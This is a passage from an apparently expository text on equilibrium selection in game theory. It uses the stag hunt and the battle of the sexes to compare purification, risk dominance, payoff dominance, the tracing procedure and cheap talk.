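If e is below 1, no type in the disturbed g(2) has a dominant action, so all-Stag and all-Hare are also equilibria. Small independent payoff disturbances therefore do not select an equilibrium, although large ones can.

Private payoffs also do not remove the odd features of the mixed equilibrium. With e = 0.1, raising the average safe payoff from 2 to 2.2 still raises the probability of Stag, from 0.679 to 0.75. With an average of 2, a hunter who believes the partner's cutoff is 2.05 instead of the equilibrium value of 2.036 should hunt stag at every possible safe payoff.

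Harsanyi presented the theorem as giving mixed equilibria full stability, but this means only that a type loses by switching when the others' behaviour stays exactly the same, and the loss can be tiny. With e = 0.01, a hunter who chooses the wrong action loses at most 0.014 out of an expected payoff of about 2.7, so the hunters would need to notice differences of about half a percent.

The theorem also leaves out equilibria that are not regular, including those that rely on a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In g(0), hunting hare together is an equilibrium, since a hunter whose partner hunts hare gets 0 from either action. But Stag is better if there is any chance of being joined. Suppose the safe payoff is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Half the hunters then have a negative safe payoff and hunt stag whatever they expect their partner to do.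 The others therefore have at least an even chance of being joined, which is enough to make Stag the better choice for any safe payoff up to 1.5. Everyone hunts stag, however small the disturbances are, so the all-Hare equilibrium is not a limit of equilibria of the disturbed games.

Independence is the most restrictive condition. Suppose the safe payoffs in the disturbed g(2) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. All three equilibria survive if the payoffs are independent, but Ui's condition leaves only one if their correlation is 0.99. A cutoff near the mixed equilibrium is impossible in the correlated case because a hunter at the cutoff no longer believes the other will hunt stag with probability 2/3. Harsanyi's interpretation therefore works for private differences in taste, but not for small errors in observing something that both hunters care about.

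### Games with several moves

When players move in turn, weakly dominated plans are common, because a bad reply doesn't lower a player's payoff if play never reaches the point where it would be made. Suppose the second hunter in g(2) sees what the first has done before choosing. Backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, gives the sensible outcome. The second hunter will match the first's choice, so the first hunts stag. In another Nash equilibrium, the second hunter plans to hunt hare whatever the first does, so the first hunts hare.

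Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add independent private shocks to each player's payoff at every end of the game, and allow some of them to be large. In the sequential hunt, a few first hunters would then go for the stag regardless. A second hunter who sees this usually gains by joining them, so the second equilibrium disappears. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe prove that in games of perfect information without payoff ties, where each player moves at most once on any path of play, only the backward induction plan is a limit of equilibria as the shocks vanish. It is a limit whatever form the shocks take.

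The result weakens if a player moves more than once. In the centipede game, two players take turns either stopping or letting a pot of money grow, and backward induction implies that the first player stops at once. If the first player carries on, the second cannot conclude that the first will probably stop next time, because the first may have unusual payoffs. Some equilibria whose plans for later moves differ from backward induction therefore survive, but in all of them the first player still stops at once. If each player's shocks all come from the same distribution, only the backward induction plan survives.

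Mixed equilibria are harder to approximate with private shocks when a game is repeated. Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris, in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study mixed equilibria in which players remember only the previous round. They find that for almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibria of the game with shocks come close to these if players still remember only one round.

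## Comparing two equilibria by risk dominance

Small independent doubts about payoffs leave both strict equilibria of g(2) in place, so an analyst still has to decide whether to expect the hunters to go for the stag or for hares. One criterion is payoff dominance, which favors an equilibrium that gives every player more than the other does. Hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hares because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 2. Risk dominance instead compares what the players stand to lose at each equilibrium. In van Damme's description, the players believe that one of two equilibria is the right one to play but do not know which, and they eventually conclude that one of them is too risky.

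The term "risk dominance" goes back at least to 1964, when Harsanyi published the chapter "A General Solution for Finite Non-cooperative Games, Based on Risk-Dominance" (listed in the bibliography *John Charles Harsanyi*). Harsanyi and Selten gave the concept its standard form in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

### Multiplying the deviation losses

A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the payoff the player loses by switching strategies while the other player does not. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses risk-dominates the other.

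In g(2), each hunter's loss is 4 − 3 = 1 at Stag and 2 − 0 = 2 at Hare, so the products are 1 and 4. Hare therefore risk-dominates Stag, although Stag payoff-dominates Hare. In general, the losses are 3 − x at Stag and x at Hare, so Stag risk-dominates when x is below 1.5 and Hare does when x is above 1.5. Stag payoff-dominates for all x from 0 to 3, so the two criteria conflict when x is between 1.5 and 3.

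Risk dominance can also give an answer when the players rank the equilibria differently. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes the Bach lover cares more about a good evening than before:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Neither concert payoff-dominates the other. The product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 4 × 1 = 4 at Bach and 1 × 2 = 2 at Stravinsky, so Bach risk-dominates Stravinsky. In the original game, where the Bach lover got 2 from Bach, both products are 2 and neither concert risk-dominates the other.

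Multiplying the losses has an advantage over adding them because the scale of a player's payoffs is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten changes none of that player's choices. If we do this to the Stravinsky lover's payoffs, both products grow tenfold and Bach's is still larger. But the sums of the losses change from 5 for Bach and 3 for Stravinsky to 14 and 21, so a rule based on sums would switch from Bach to Stravinsky.

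The product comes from Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose two people each propose a division of 10, and get it only if their proposals agree. Every division that gives both of them something is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates loses their whole share. Nash selected the division with the largest product, so 5 and 5 (25) beats 8 and 2 (16). Harsanyi and Selten deliberately matched this because they thought it "desirable to reproduce the result of Nash's cooperative bargaining theory" (quoted in van Damme and Carlsson, 1993, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*).

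### Three tests that give the same answer

Call the equilibria A and B. Let player 1's deviation losses be A₁ and B₁, and player 2's be A₂ and B₂. If player 1 thinks the other will choose A with probability p, the advantage of A over B is pA₁ − (1−p)B₁. Player 1's critical probability for A is therefore

c₁ = B₁/(A₁ + B₁),

and player 2's is c₂ = B₂/(A₂ + B₂). Equilibrium A risk-dominates B exactly when c₁ + c₂ is less than 1. To see this, write the condition as c₁ < 1 − c₂, which is

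B₁/(A₁ + B₁) < A₂/(A₂ + B₂).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives B₁B₂ < A₁A₂.

In g(2) the critical probabilities for Stag are 2/3 each. They sum to 4/3, which is more than 1, so Stag is risk-dominated. In the concert game with the higher stake, the Bach lover needs only a 1/5 chance that the other player goes to Bach, and the other player needs a 2/3 chance that the Bach lover does. These sum to 0.87, so Bach risk-dominates. The test also applies to two hunters whose safe payoffs differ but are known to both. Each hunter's critical probability is a third of their safe payoff, so Stag risk-dominates when the safe payoffs sum to less than 3. For example, it does so when the safe payoffs are 2 and 0.5, although the hunter with the safe payoff of 2 would not hunt stag on an even chance of being joined.

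Another test compares areas in a square whose sides show the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose A. A is a best reply for both players in a rectangle with area (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), and B is a best reply for both in a rectangle with area c₁c₂. The first area minus the second is 1 − c₁ − c₂, so the equilibrium with the larger region is the risk-dominant one. In g(2), Stag's region covers 1/9 of the square and Hare's covers 4/9. In the remaining 4/9, Stag is the best reply for one hunter and Hare for the other. Van Damme notes that the larger region also matters in models where people learn from experience and occasionally experiment, because a few experiments are less likely to push play out of it.

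In a symmetric game the two critical probabilities are equal, so they sum to less than 1 when each is below 1/2. The risk-dominant action is then the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent in g(2), Stag has an expected payoff of 2 and Hare has 2.5. Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Global Games*, use this test to define risk dominance in symmetric games and the product of losses to define it in other games. The test can fail in an asymmetric game. In the concert game with the higher stake, players who followed it would each go alone to their own favourite concert.

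### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten showed that the product rule is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. First, the rule must give exactly one of three verdicts: A dominates B, B dominates A, or neither dominates. Second, if the game is symmetric and one player prefers A while the other prefers B, the verdict must be that neither dominates. Third, two games with the same best replies must get the same verdict. Fourth, if A dominates B or neither dominates, then raising one player's payoff at A and leaving all other payoffs unchanged must make A dominate B.

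Van Damme sketches the argument, which can be illustrated with the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. The original battle of the sexes is unchanged if we swap both the people and the composers, so neither concert dominates. If we raise the Bach lover's payoff from meeting at Stravinsky from 1 to 4, Stravinsky dominates Bach by the last axiom. The Bach lover's losses are then 2 at Bach and 4 at Stravinsky, so the Bach lover's critical probability for Bach is 4/6 = 2/3, the same as the Stravinsky lover's. Both hunters have this critical probability for Stag in g(2), so the two games have the same best replies and Hare must dominate Stag.

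The same steps work in general. Best replies depend only on the two critical probabilities, so the risk-dominance comparison does too. When these probabilities sum to 1, the game has the same best replies as some symmetric game with opposed preferences, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Raising a player's payoff at A lowers that player's critical probability for A. Every game with a sum below 1 can therefore be reached from a game with sum 1 by making A more attractive, and every game with a sum above 1 by making B more attractive.

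The requirement about best replies is the most open to dispute, because it means risk dominance does not depend on how much the players gain from each other's choices. Suppose we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff in g(2) whenever the other hunts stag. A hunter cannot affect this deduction, so no best reply changes. But hunting stag together now gives each hunter 1 and hunting hare together gives each 2, so Hare is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. Lahiri (2026) makes the same point with a very similar hunt in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, and objects that the conversion hides the conflict between the two criteria. Someone who thinks the hunters would be drawn to the payoff of 4 in g(2) has to reject this requirement.

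### The tracing procedure

The product of losses applies only to two-by-two games. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by a two-stage reasoning process that starts from uncertainty about which of two equilibria will be played.

In the first stage the players form provisional beliefs. Each player assumes that the others already know which equilibrium is the solution, gives probability z to the first equilibrium and 1 − z to the second, and chooses a best reply. Nobody knows another player's z, so everybody treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In g(2) a hunter hunts stag if z, the probability of the stag equilibrium, is above 2/3. The other hunter's initial belief, called the prior, is therefore that this hunter will hunt stag with probability 1/3.

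In the second stage, the tracing procedure, the players move gradually from the prior to beliefs that fit everyone's plans. Each player evaluates an action by

(1 − t) × its payoff against the prior + t × its payoff against the other's current plan,

where t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the players simply reply to the prior. At t = 1 they are playing the actual game, so their plans must form one of its equilibria. If this is one of the two equilibria under comparison, it risk-dominates the other.

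Starting from 1/3 in g(2), Stag pays 4/3 against the prior and Hare pays 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, so both hunters plan to hunt hare. The procedure then runs as follows:

| t | Payoff from Stag | Payoff from Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Hare's advantage is 1 + t throughout, so neither hunter has a reason to change plans, and the process ends with both hunting hare.

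In two-by-two games the players never need to revise their first plans. The prior probability that player 2 chooses A is 1 − c₂, so player 1 starts with A if 1 − c₂ is above c₁. Player 2 starts with A if 1 − c₁ is above c₂. Both conditions are equivalent to c₁ + c₂ < 1, which is why the general definition agrees with the product rule. If the sum is exactly 1, the prior is the mixed equilibrium. In the original battle of the sexes, for example, each player goes to their own favourite concert with prior probability 2/3, and neither concert risk-dominates the other.

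Van Damme shows that under other priors in g(2), the hunters' initial plans can differ. Suppose the prior gives the row hunter a 0.5 chance of hunting stag and the column hunter a 0.9 chance. The row hunter then plans to hunt stag, and the column hunter plans to hunt hare. As t rises, each puts more weight on the other's plan. The row hunter's estimate of being joined is 0.9(1 − t), which falls to the critical 2/3 at t = 0.26. The column hunter's is 0.5(1 − t) + t, which reaches 2/3 only at t = 0.33. The row hunter therefore switches to hare first, and both end at Hare. If the prior for the row hunter is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the column hunter switches first, at t = 0.17, and both end at Stag.

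The two hunters can also reach their thresholds at the same moment, as with priors of 0.5 and 1. The path then splits and leads to all three equilibria of g(2). Harsanyi and Selten dealt with this by adding a small penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero, then letting the penalty shrink. In this example the result is the mixed equilibrium. Schanuel and colleagues later found difficulties in the construction and showed in 1991 that it can be repaired.

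### Treating each type as an agent

Harsanyi and Selten applied their theory to agents, with a separate agent for every situation in which a player might have to choose. In a Bayesian game, each type is therefore an agent, as in Selten's version of the lottery game, so we can compare Bayesian equilibria by risk dominance too.

Take g(1), and again let each hunter independently be an always-Hare type with probability q. The comparison is then between two agents with two actions each, the C types, whose safe payoff is 1. A C's deviation loss at the Stag equilibrium is the average payoff from Stag minus the average payoff from Hare,

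4(1 − q) − (2 − q) = 2 − 3q.

If the other hunter hunts hare as type C, then every possible partner hunts hare, so a C gets 0 from Stag and 1 from Hare. The loss from deviating at the Hare equilibrium is therefore 1. At the Stag equilibrium the loss is 2 − 3q, so Stag risk-dominates Hare when 2 − 3q is positive and (2 − 3q)² is greater than 1, which means q is below 1/3. Stag remains an equilibrium as long as 2 − 3q is not negative, which means q is at most 2/3.

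| q | Loss at Stag | Product at Stag | Product at Hare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Stag risk-dominates |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 1 | Stag risk-dominates |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | Hare risk-dominates |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | Hare risk-dominates |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | – | 1 | only Hare is an equilibrium |

At q = 0.4, a C expects 2.4 in the Stag equilibrium and 1 in the Hare equilibrium, but Hare still risk-dominates. Using average payoffs before the lottery gives the same result, because it multiplies every loss by the probability of being a C. For other safe payoffs x, Stag risk-dominates when q is below 1 − 2x/3 and remains an equilibrium up to q = 1 − x/3. With x = 2, Hare risk-dominates even at q = 0.

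If each hunter has two types and neither type has a dominant action, there are four agents, and the product rule no longer applies, but the tracing procedure does. Suppose that each hunter's safe payoff is independently 1 with probability s and 2 otherwise. All-Stag and all-Hare are both equilibria. Under uniform uncertainty between them, the prior probability of hunting stag is 2/3 for a hunter with a safe payoff of 1 and 1/3 for a hunter with a safe payoff of 2.

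With s = 0.8, the prior chance of being joined is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. That is enough for hunters with a safe payoff of 1, who need at least 1/3, but not for those with a safe payoff of 2, who need at least 2/3. So 80% of hunters initially plan to hunt stag. As t increases, the estimated chance of being joined rises from 0.6 towards 0.8. It reaches 2/3 at t = 1/3, where hunting hare stops being the best plan for hunters with a safe payoff of 2, and the procedure leads to all-Stag.

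With s = 0.5, the chance of being joined is 0.5 both under the prior and under the first plans, so no type ever wants to switch. The procedure ends at an equilibrium in which hunters with a safe payoff of 1 hunt stag and those with 2 hunt hare. Neither all-Stag nor all-Hare risk-dominates the other, and the same holds for any s between 1/3 and 2/3. This result disappears if every hunter is given the average safe payoff, because g(x) with a known x has no such intermediate equilibrium.

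### More than two actions

When a game has more than two strict equilibria, comparing them in pairs can run in circles. Harsanyi and Selten's book contains an example, and a simple one has three actions. The table gives a player's payoff from each row action against each column action, and the game is the same for both players:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
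| **C** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three matching outcomes are strict equilibria and give each player a payoff of 3. If each player expects the other to choose A or B, C is never a best reply, so we can compare A and B as in a two-by-two game. A player loses 3 by switching to B when both play A, but only 1 by switching to A when both play B, so A risk-dominates B. In the same way, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A.

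Harsanyi and Selten's full theory can still select an equilibrium when the comparisons form such a cycle. If several equilibria remain tied, the tracing procedure starts again from their average. In this game the average assigns probability 1/3 to each action, which is already a mixed equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is then 5/3, although any of the three matching outcomes would give both players 3.

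The full theory is also problematic in some games that look easy. van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, showed that its solution can differ from the equilibrium left after repeatedly deleting dominated actions. This can happen because Harsanyi and Selten first suppose that every player makes small mistakes, and an action that is dominated in the original game may not be dominated once such mistakes are possible.

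Selten (1995) extended the comparison in *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games*, using eleven axioms to characterise a numerical measure of risk dominance. The measure applies to games in which every player has two actions and uses a different one in each of the two strict equilibria, provided that each player's gain from switching depends linearly on the probabilities of the others' actions.

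*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced a criterion for games with any number of actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action in it is a best reply whenever they assign probability at least p to the others playing their parts. In g(x), all-Stag is p-dominant when p is at least x/3. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2. The criterion avoids circles, but it may select no equilibrium. In the game with three actions, each equilibrium is p-dominant only when p is at least 3/4, because a player who expects A with probability below 3/4 and C otherwise should choose C.

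Harsanyi moved to a different theory in 1995. It assigns each Nash equilibrium a theoretical probability of being the outcome and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability, if it is unique. Because the theory ranks all the equilibria by a single number, the ranking cannot be circular. Harsanyi (1995), in *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Incomplete Information*, applied the theory to games in which players have private information.

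### More than two players

Now suppose there are n hunters. A hunter who chooses stag gets 1 if all the others do too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare gets x, between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to hunt stag, and also for everyone to hunt hare.

In the first stage of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, a hunter gives probability z to all the others hunting stag, and joins them if z is above x. The prior probability that any one hunter goes for the stag is therefore 1 − x. The procedure then treats the hunters as independent, so the chance that all n − 1 others hunt stag is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Stag risk-dominates when

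(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

Van Damme and Carlsson compared this result with three other rules. One, which the economist Werner Güth proposed, keeps the product of deviation losses. Another, due to Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen, keeps the test against opponents who choose either action with probability 1/2. The last assumes that each hunter sees the safe payoff with a slight error. A hunter at the threshold then thinks every number of companions from none to n − 1 equally likely, so hunting stag is best when x is below 1/n. The table gives the safe payoff below which each rule selects Stag:

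| Hunters | Product of losses | 50-50 opponents | Tracing procedure | Slight errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

With three hunters and a safe payoff of 0.35, the tracing procedure selects Stag and the rule based on slight errors selects Hare. Keeping the product of losses gives the least plausible answer, because that answer doesn't depend on the number of hunters, yet a hunt that needs ten people is surely riskier than one that needs two.

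The rules diverge because they make different assumptions about how closely the other hunters' actions are linked. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure is inconsistent on this. A hunter deciding what to do supposes that the others will all act alike, but in the beliefs about that hunter's partners, their actions are independent. Güth objected to the first assumption in 1985 and suggested that a player's doubts about each opponent should be independent from the start.

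Van Damme points out that the 1/n rule also selects the equilibrium with the higher potential. A potential is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player switches. Suppose it is 0 when everyone hunts hare, and the hunters then move to Stag one at a time. Each of the first n − 1 loses x by moving and the last gains 1 − x, so the potential ends at 1 − nx, which is positive when x is below 1/n.

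The link between risk dominance and learning also may not hold with more than two players. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* shows that the risk-dominant strategy can then have the smaller basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which a population drifts towards it. Suppose, for example, that three hunters have a safe payoff of 0.3. Stag risk-dominates Hare because 0.7² = 0.49 is above 0.3. But hunting stag has a higher payoff than hunting hare only if the share of stag hunters in the population is above √0.3, or about 0.55, so a population that starts evenly divided drifts to Hare.

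Types that always hunt hare also make stag hunting harder to sustain in a larger group. If each of n hunters independently has probability q of being such a type, the others can keep hunting stag together only if (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all their partners are willing, is at least the safe payoff x. With ten hunters and x = 0.5, this condition holds for q = 0.05, where the probability is 0.63, but fails for q = 0.1, where it is 0.39.

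### Replacing the uniform belief

The first stage of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure treats every value of z as equally likely, which is a strong assumption about people who know something of each other. Olcina and Urbano, in work first released as a working paper in 1993, studied two-by-two games in which players start with imprecise priors that meet only weak restrictions. They found that a large class of rules for revising those beliefs still leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

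Lahiri assumes that a player is unsure how likely the other is to choose an action. The player spreads belief evenly over probabilities below 1/2 and evenly over those above 1/2, but may give one range more weight than the other. An action wins for a player if it is the better reply with probability above 1/2 under this belief.

Let w be the weight that a hunter in g(2) puts on the upper half, meaning on the other hunter being more likely than not to hunt stag. Stag is the better reply when the other hunts stag with probability above 2/3. The hunter gives this a chance of 2w/3, which exceeds 1/2 if w is above 3/4, and then Stag wins. For example, Stag wins for a hunter who is 80% sure that the other is more likely than not to hunt stag. When the safe payoff is 2.25 or more, the critical probability is at least 3/4, and no belief of this form makes Stag win.

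Lahiri's test can select the action with the lower average payoff. With w = 0.8, the partner's probability of hunting stag averages 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The average payoff is then 2.6 for Stag and 2.65 for Hare, so a hunter who maximises average payoff should hunt hare, although the test selects Stag. That hunter would hunt stag only if w were at least 5/6. With the uniform belief, the test and average payoff always select the same action, because the belief's average and midpoint are both 1/2.

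In the battle of the sexes, the main application, Lahiri objects that risk dominance sends each player to their own favourite concert. This follows from defining risk dominance for one player at a time. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition the two concerts tie, so neither is selected. Lahiri breaks the tie by supposing that the Stravinsky lover thinks the Bach lover is strongly biased towards Bach, with w above 3/4, while the Bach lover keeps the uniform belief. Both then go to Bach. If the Bach lover held the corresponding belief about the Stravinsky lover instead, both would go to Stravinsky, so the outcome depends entirely on which player the analyst gives the non-uniform belief.

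## When payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree

When the safe payoff x is between 1.5 and 3, payoff dominance selects Stag in g(x) and risk dominance selects Hare. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory puts payoff dominance first, so it selects Stag in g(2), and also in g(2.9), where a hunter should go for the stag only if at least 97% sure of being joined. In 1995, Harsanyi published a theory that does not use payoff dominance.

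### Common interest as a reason to hunt stag

The case for payoff dominance starts from the hunters' common interest in the stag, since no outcome of g(2) gives either of them more than 4. Harsanyi and Selten assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality, so they will not settle for an equilibrium that is worse for everybody. Gold and Colman (2018) write in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Harsanyi and Selten thought risk mattered only when players were unsure what the others would do. On this view, players have no such uncertainty when one equilibrium is best for everyone.

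This common interest does not easily give one hunter a reason to act. Gold and Colman show the difficulty in a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low, and get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and almost everybody chooses it. But although High stands out, a player has a reason to choose it only if the other player will, and the other player is in the same position.

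Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either action leads to a contradiction. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5, but the other player can make the same calculation and will choose High for certain. The same objection applies to the 50-50 test for risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure avoids it by letting beliefs change along with plans.

Caring about the other player's payoff doesn't solve the problem either. In Hi-Lo the two players always get the same payoff, so giving weight to the other's payoff changes nothing. If each hunter in g(2) values the average of the two payoffs, hunting stag together is worth 4, hunting hare together 2, and a mismatch 1.5. Stag now risk-dominates Hare, because the deviation losses are 2.5 at Stag and 0.5 at Hare, but both matching outcomes are still equilibria.

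Gold and Colman prefer an explanation called team reasoning. Each player works out which pair of actions is best for the pair and plays their part in it. In g(2) that means hunting stag. This works if both hunters know that both reason this way. If a hunter thinks the partner is a team reasoner with probability t and will otherwise hunt hare, hunting stag maximises the hunter's own payoff only when t is at least 2/3. Gold and Colman also doubt that anyone can show rationality requires people to think as members of a group. They think a moral argument for doing so would be better.

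With more than two players, collective rationality can leave every player worse off. In an example from van Damme, player 3 decides whether to let players 1 and 2 play a coordination game. If player 3 refuses, all three get 1. If players 1 and 2 play and both choose A, all three get 2. If both choose B, they get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If their choices differ, nobody gets anything. There is an equilibrium in which player 3 lets them play and both choose A, and it gives everyone more than a refusal does. But once player 3 has agreed, players 1 and 2 both do better by coordinating on B. If player 3 expects them to choose B, player 3 refuses, and everyone gets 1.

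Risk dominance avoids these problems because it uses only each player's own payoffs and beliefs. But it ignores how much the players could gain together, so it selects Hare in g(1.6), even though hunting stag together gives each hunter two and a half times as much and a hunter needs only a 53% chance of being joined to prefer stag.

Van Damme reports a 1996 result by Norde and colleagues that is a problem for both criteria. For any equilibrium of a game, some larger game contains the original and has a unique solution that includes that equilibrium. The solution is therefore Stag in g(2) for one larger game and Hare for another, so a rule that always selects the same equilibrium of g(2) must select the wrong one in one of them.

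### Aumann's argument about promises

The hunters could simply agree to hunt stag. Neither would then gain by breaking the agreement alone, so it seems to enforce itself.

Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to hunt stag gives the other hunter no new information. A row hunter who intends to hunt hare gets 3 if the column hunter hunts stag and 2 if the column hunter hunts hare. A row hunter who intends to hunt stag gets 4 or 0 in the same cases. Either way, the row hunter wants the column hunter to hunt stag, and so would promise to hunt stag. A column hunter who would have hunted hare without the promise should therefore still hunt hare after hearing it.

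Harsanyi and Selten knew this argument before Aumann published it and discussed it in the postscript to their 1988 book. They admitted that free communication might not help the players unless, from the start, "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". Anyone who considers payoff dominance essential must therefore build it into the definition of rationality. Gold and Colman say that Harsanyi and Selten regarded this extra axiom as an unsatisfactory, temporary solution.

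Harsanyi had abandoned the payoff-dominance axiom by the time he published *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). Gold and Colman trace the change to a footnote in which he explains that Aumann's argument convinced him. The new theory instead assigns probabilities to equilibria based on how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy.

Aumann's argument shows that talk cannot create trust between the hunters, but it leaves open the possibility that they trusted each other from the start. Someone who believes that rational players choose the better equilibrium can therefore accept every step. But the argument removes the most natural way of deriving payoff dominance from individual rationality, which is to say that the players would agree on the better equilibrium and then keep to the agreement.

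The argument also depends on a lone hare hunter getting x+1 instead of x. If the payoff were x either way, a hunter who intends to hunt hare would gain nothing from the partner hunting stag, and so would have no reason to lie. In the battle of the sexes, someone who intends to go to Bach wants the other to believe it so that they meet there.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin drew a related distinction in a 1996 survey of cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In g(2), a promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force, but suspected that talking would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate on stag.

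One reason to share their suspicion is that Aumann's argument starts with a hunter who has already decided to hunt hare. A hunter who makes the promise first and decides afterwards does best to keep it if the partner believes it.

Another is that people may dislike breaking promises. Suppose that a hunter who promises Stag and then hunts hare loses k, so the promise affects payoffs and is no longer cheap talk. Hare then yields 2 + p − k, where p is the probability of being joined, so Stag is a best reply when p is at least (2 − k)/3. With k = 0.5, the critical probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

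### Messages between private types

When payoffs are private, players can also learn something about each other's types from messages. Baliga and Sjöström use this in their 2004 arms race model, where w is a country's private cost of arming, m its gain from arming alone and v its loss from being the only one unarmed. If the multiplier condition holds and the countries cannot talk, every country arms. Every type wants its neighbour to stay unarmed, so talking seems unlikely to help.

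Suppose tough types, those with low costs, were expected to send a hawkish message and mild types a dovish one. Tough types would rather pretend to be mild, because a hawkish message would make the neighbour arm.

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the toughest and the mildest types both send the dovish message and the types in between send the hawkish one. If both messages are hawkish, neither country arms. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both countries arm. If both are dovish, the toughest types arm and the mildest do not.

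Each group has a reason to keep to its message. The mildest types want to avoid arms races, and a hawkish message would start one with most neighbours. The toughest types intend to arm anyway, and a dovish message lets them do so while a mild neighbour stays unarmed. The middle types care most about matching their neighbour's action, which they can always predict after sending a hawkish message.

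The dovish exchange works because it removes the middle types, leaving a gap between the toughest and mildest types that stops fear from spreading from one type to the next.

For example, suppose that costs are uniform between 0 and 8 and v = 10, which satisfies the multiplier condition. With m = 0.08, 1% of types arm whatever their neighbour does. Under the equations in Baliga and Sjöström's paper, the middle types have costs between 1.12 and 1.58. After two dovish messages, a country thinks there is a 15% chance that its neighbour is one of the toughest types, so its expected loss from staying unarmed is 1.48. Arming costs it w, less an average gain of 0.07, so countries with costs above 1.55 stay unarmed, including all the mildest types.

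As m falls, peace becomes more likely:

| Always arm | Toughest group | Middle group | Mildest group | Neither country arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 5.8% | 80.3% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 92.7% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 95% |

Baliga and Sjöström proved the general result that, if the multiplier condition holds, there is an equilibrium with messages in which the probability of arming is as low as one likes, provided m is small enough.

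In their model, a small m means both that few types always arm and that a country gains little by arming against a neighbour it has deceived. In g(x), however, a hare hunter gains 1 if the partner hunts stag, however rare the dominant types are. A middle hunter who sends the hawkish message instead of the dovish one gains 4 − x on meeting another middle hunter, but loses 1 on meeting a mild one, who would otherwise have hunted stag. If the middle types have safe payoffs close to 3, there must be about as many of them as there are mild types. Rare dominant types are therefore not enough to make the messages work in the stag hunt. The gain from deceiving a partner must also be small.

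Messages are more reliable when players disagree only about which action to coordinate on. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2021) study players who exchange messages and then choose L or R. Each player has a private type u between 0 and 1 and gets u if both choose R, 1 − u if both choose L, and 0 if they mismatch. Heller and Kuzmics call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the messages, no further talk could lead the players to an equilibrium that is better for them.

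They prove that an equilibrium has this property exactly when it meets three conditions. The players never mismatch, they choose the outcome that both prefer if there is one, and their messages reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly. If one player has u = 0.9 and the other has u = 0.45, meeting at R would give them 1.35 in total and meeting at L only 0.65. They may still end up at L, because everybody would claim to care strongly if that could change the outcome.

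The proof requires that each type's preferred outcome is also risk-dominant for that type. Heller and Kuzmics show that for types like the hunters in g(2), equilibria with mismatches can be communication-proof. Talk therefore guarantees a match when payoff dominance and risk dominance agree, but not when they conflict.

### Learning with rare mistakes

Players may learn from many hunts instead of reasoning about one. Suppose that everyone in a population playing g(2) hunts hare. In 1990, Arthur Robson pointed out that a few people could escape this outcome by using a signal that nobody else uses, which he called a secret handshake. They hunt stag when a partner returns the signal and hare otherwise. They get 4 with each other and 2 with everyone else, so they do better than the rest, who always get 2.

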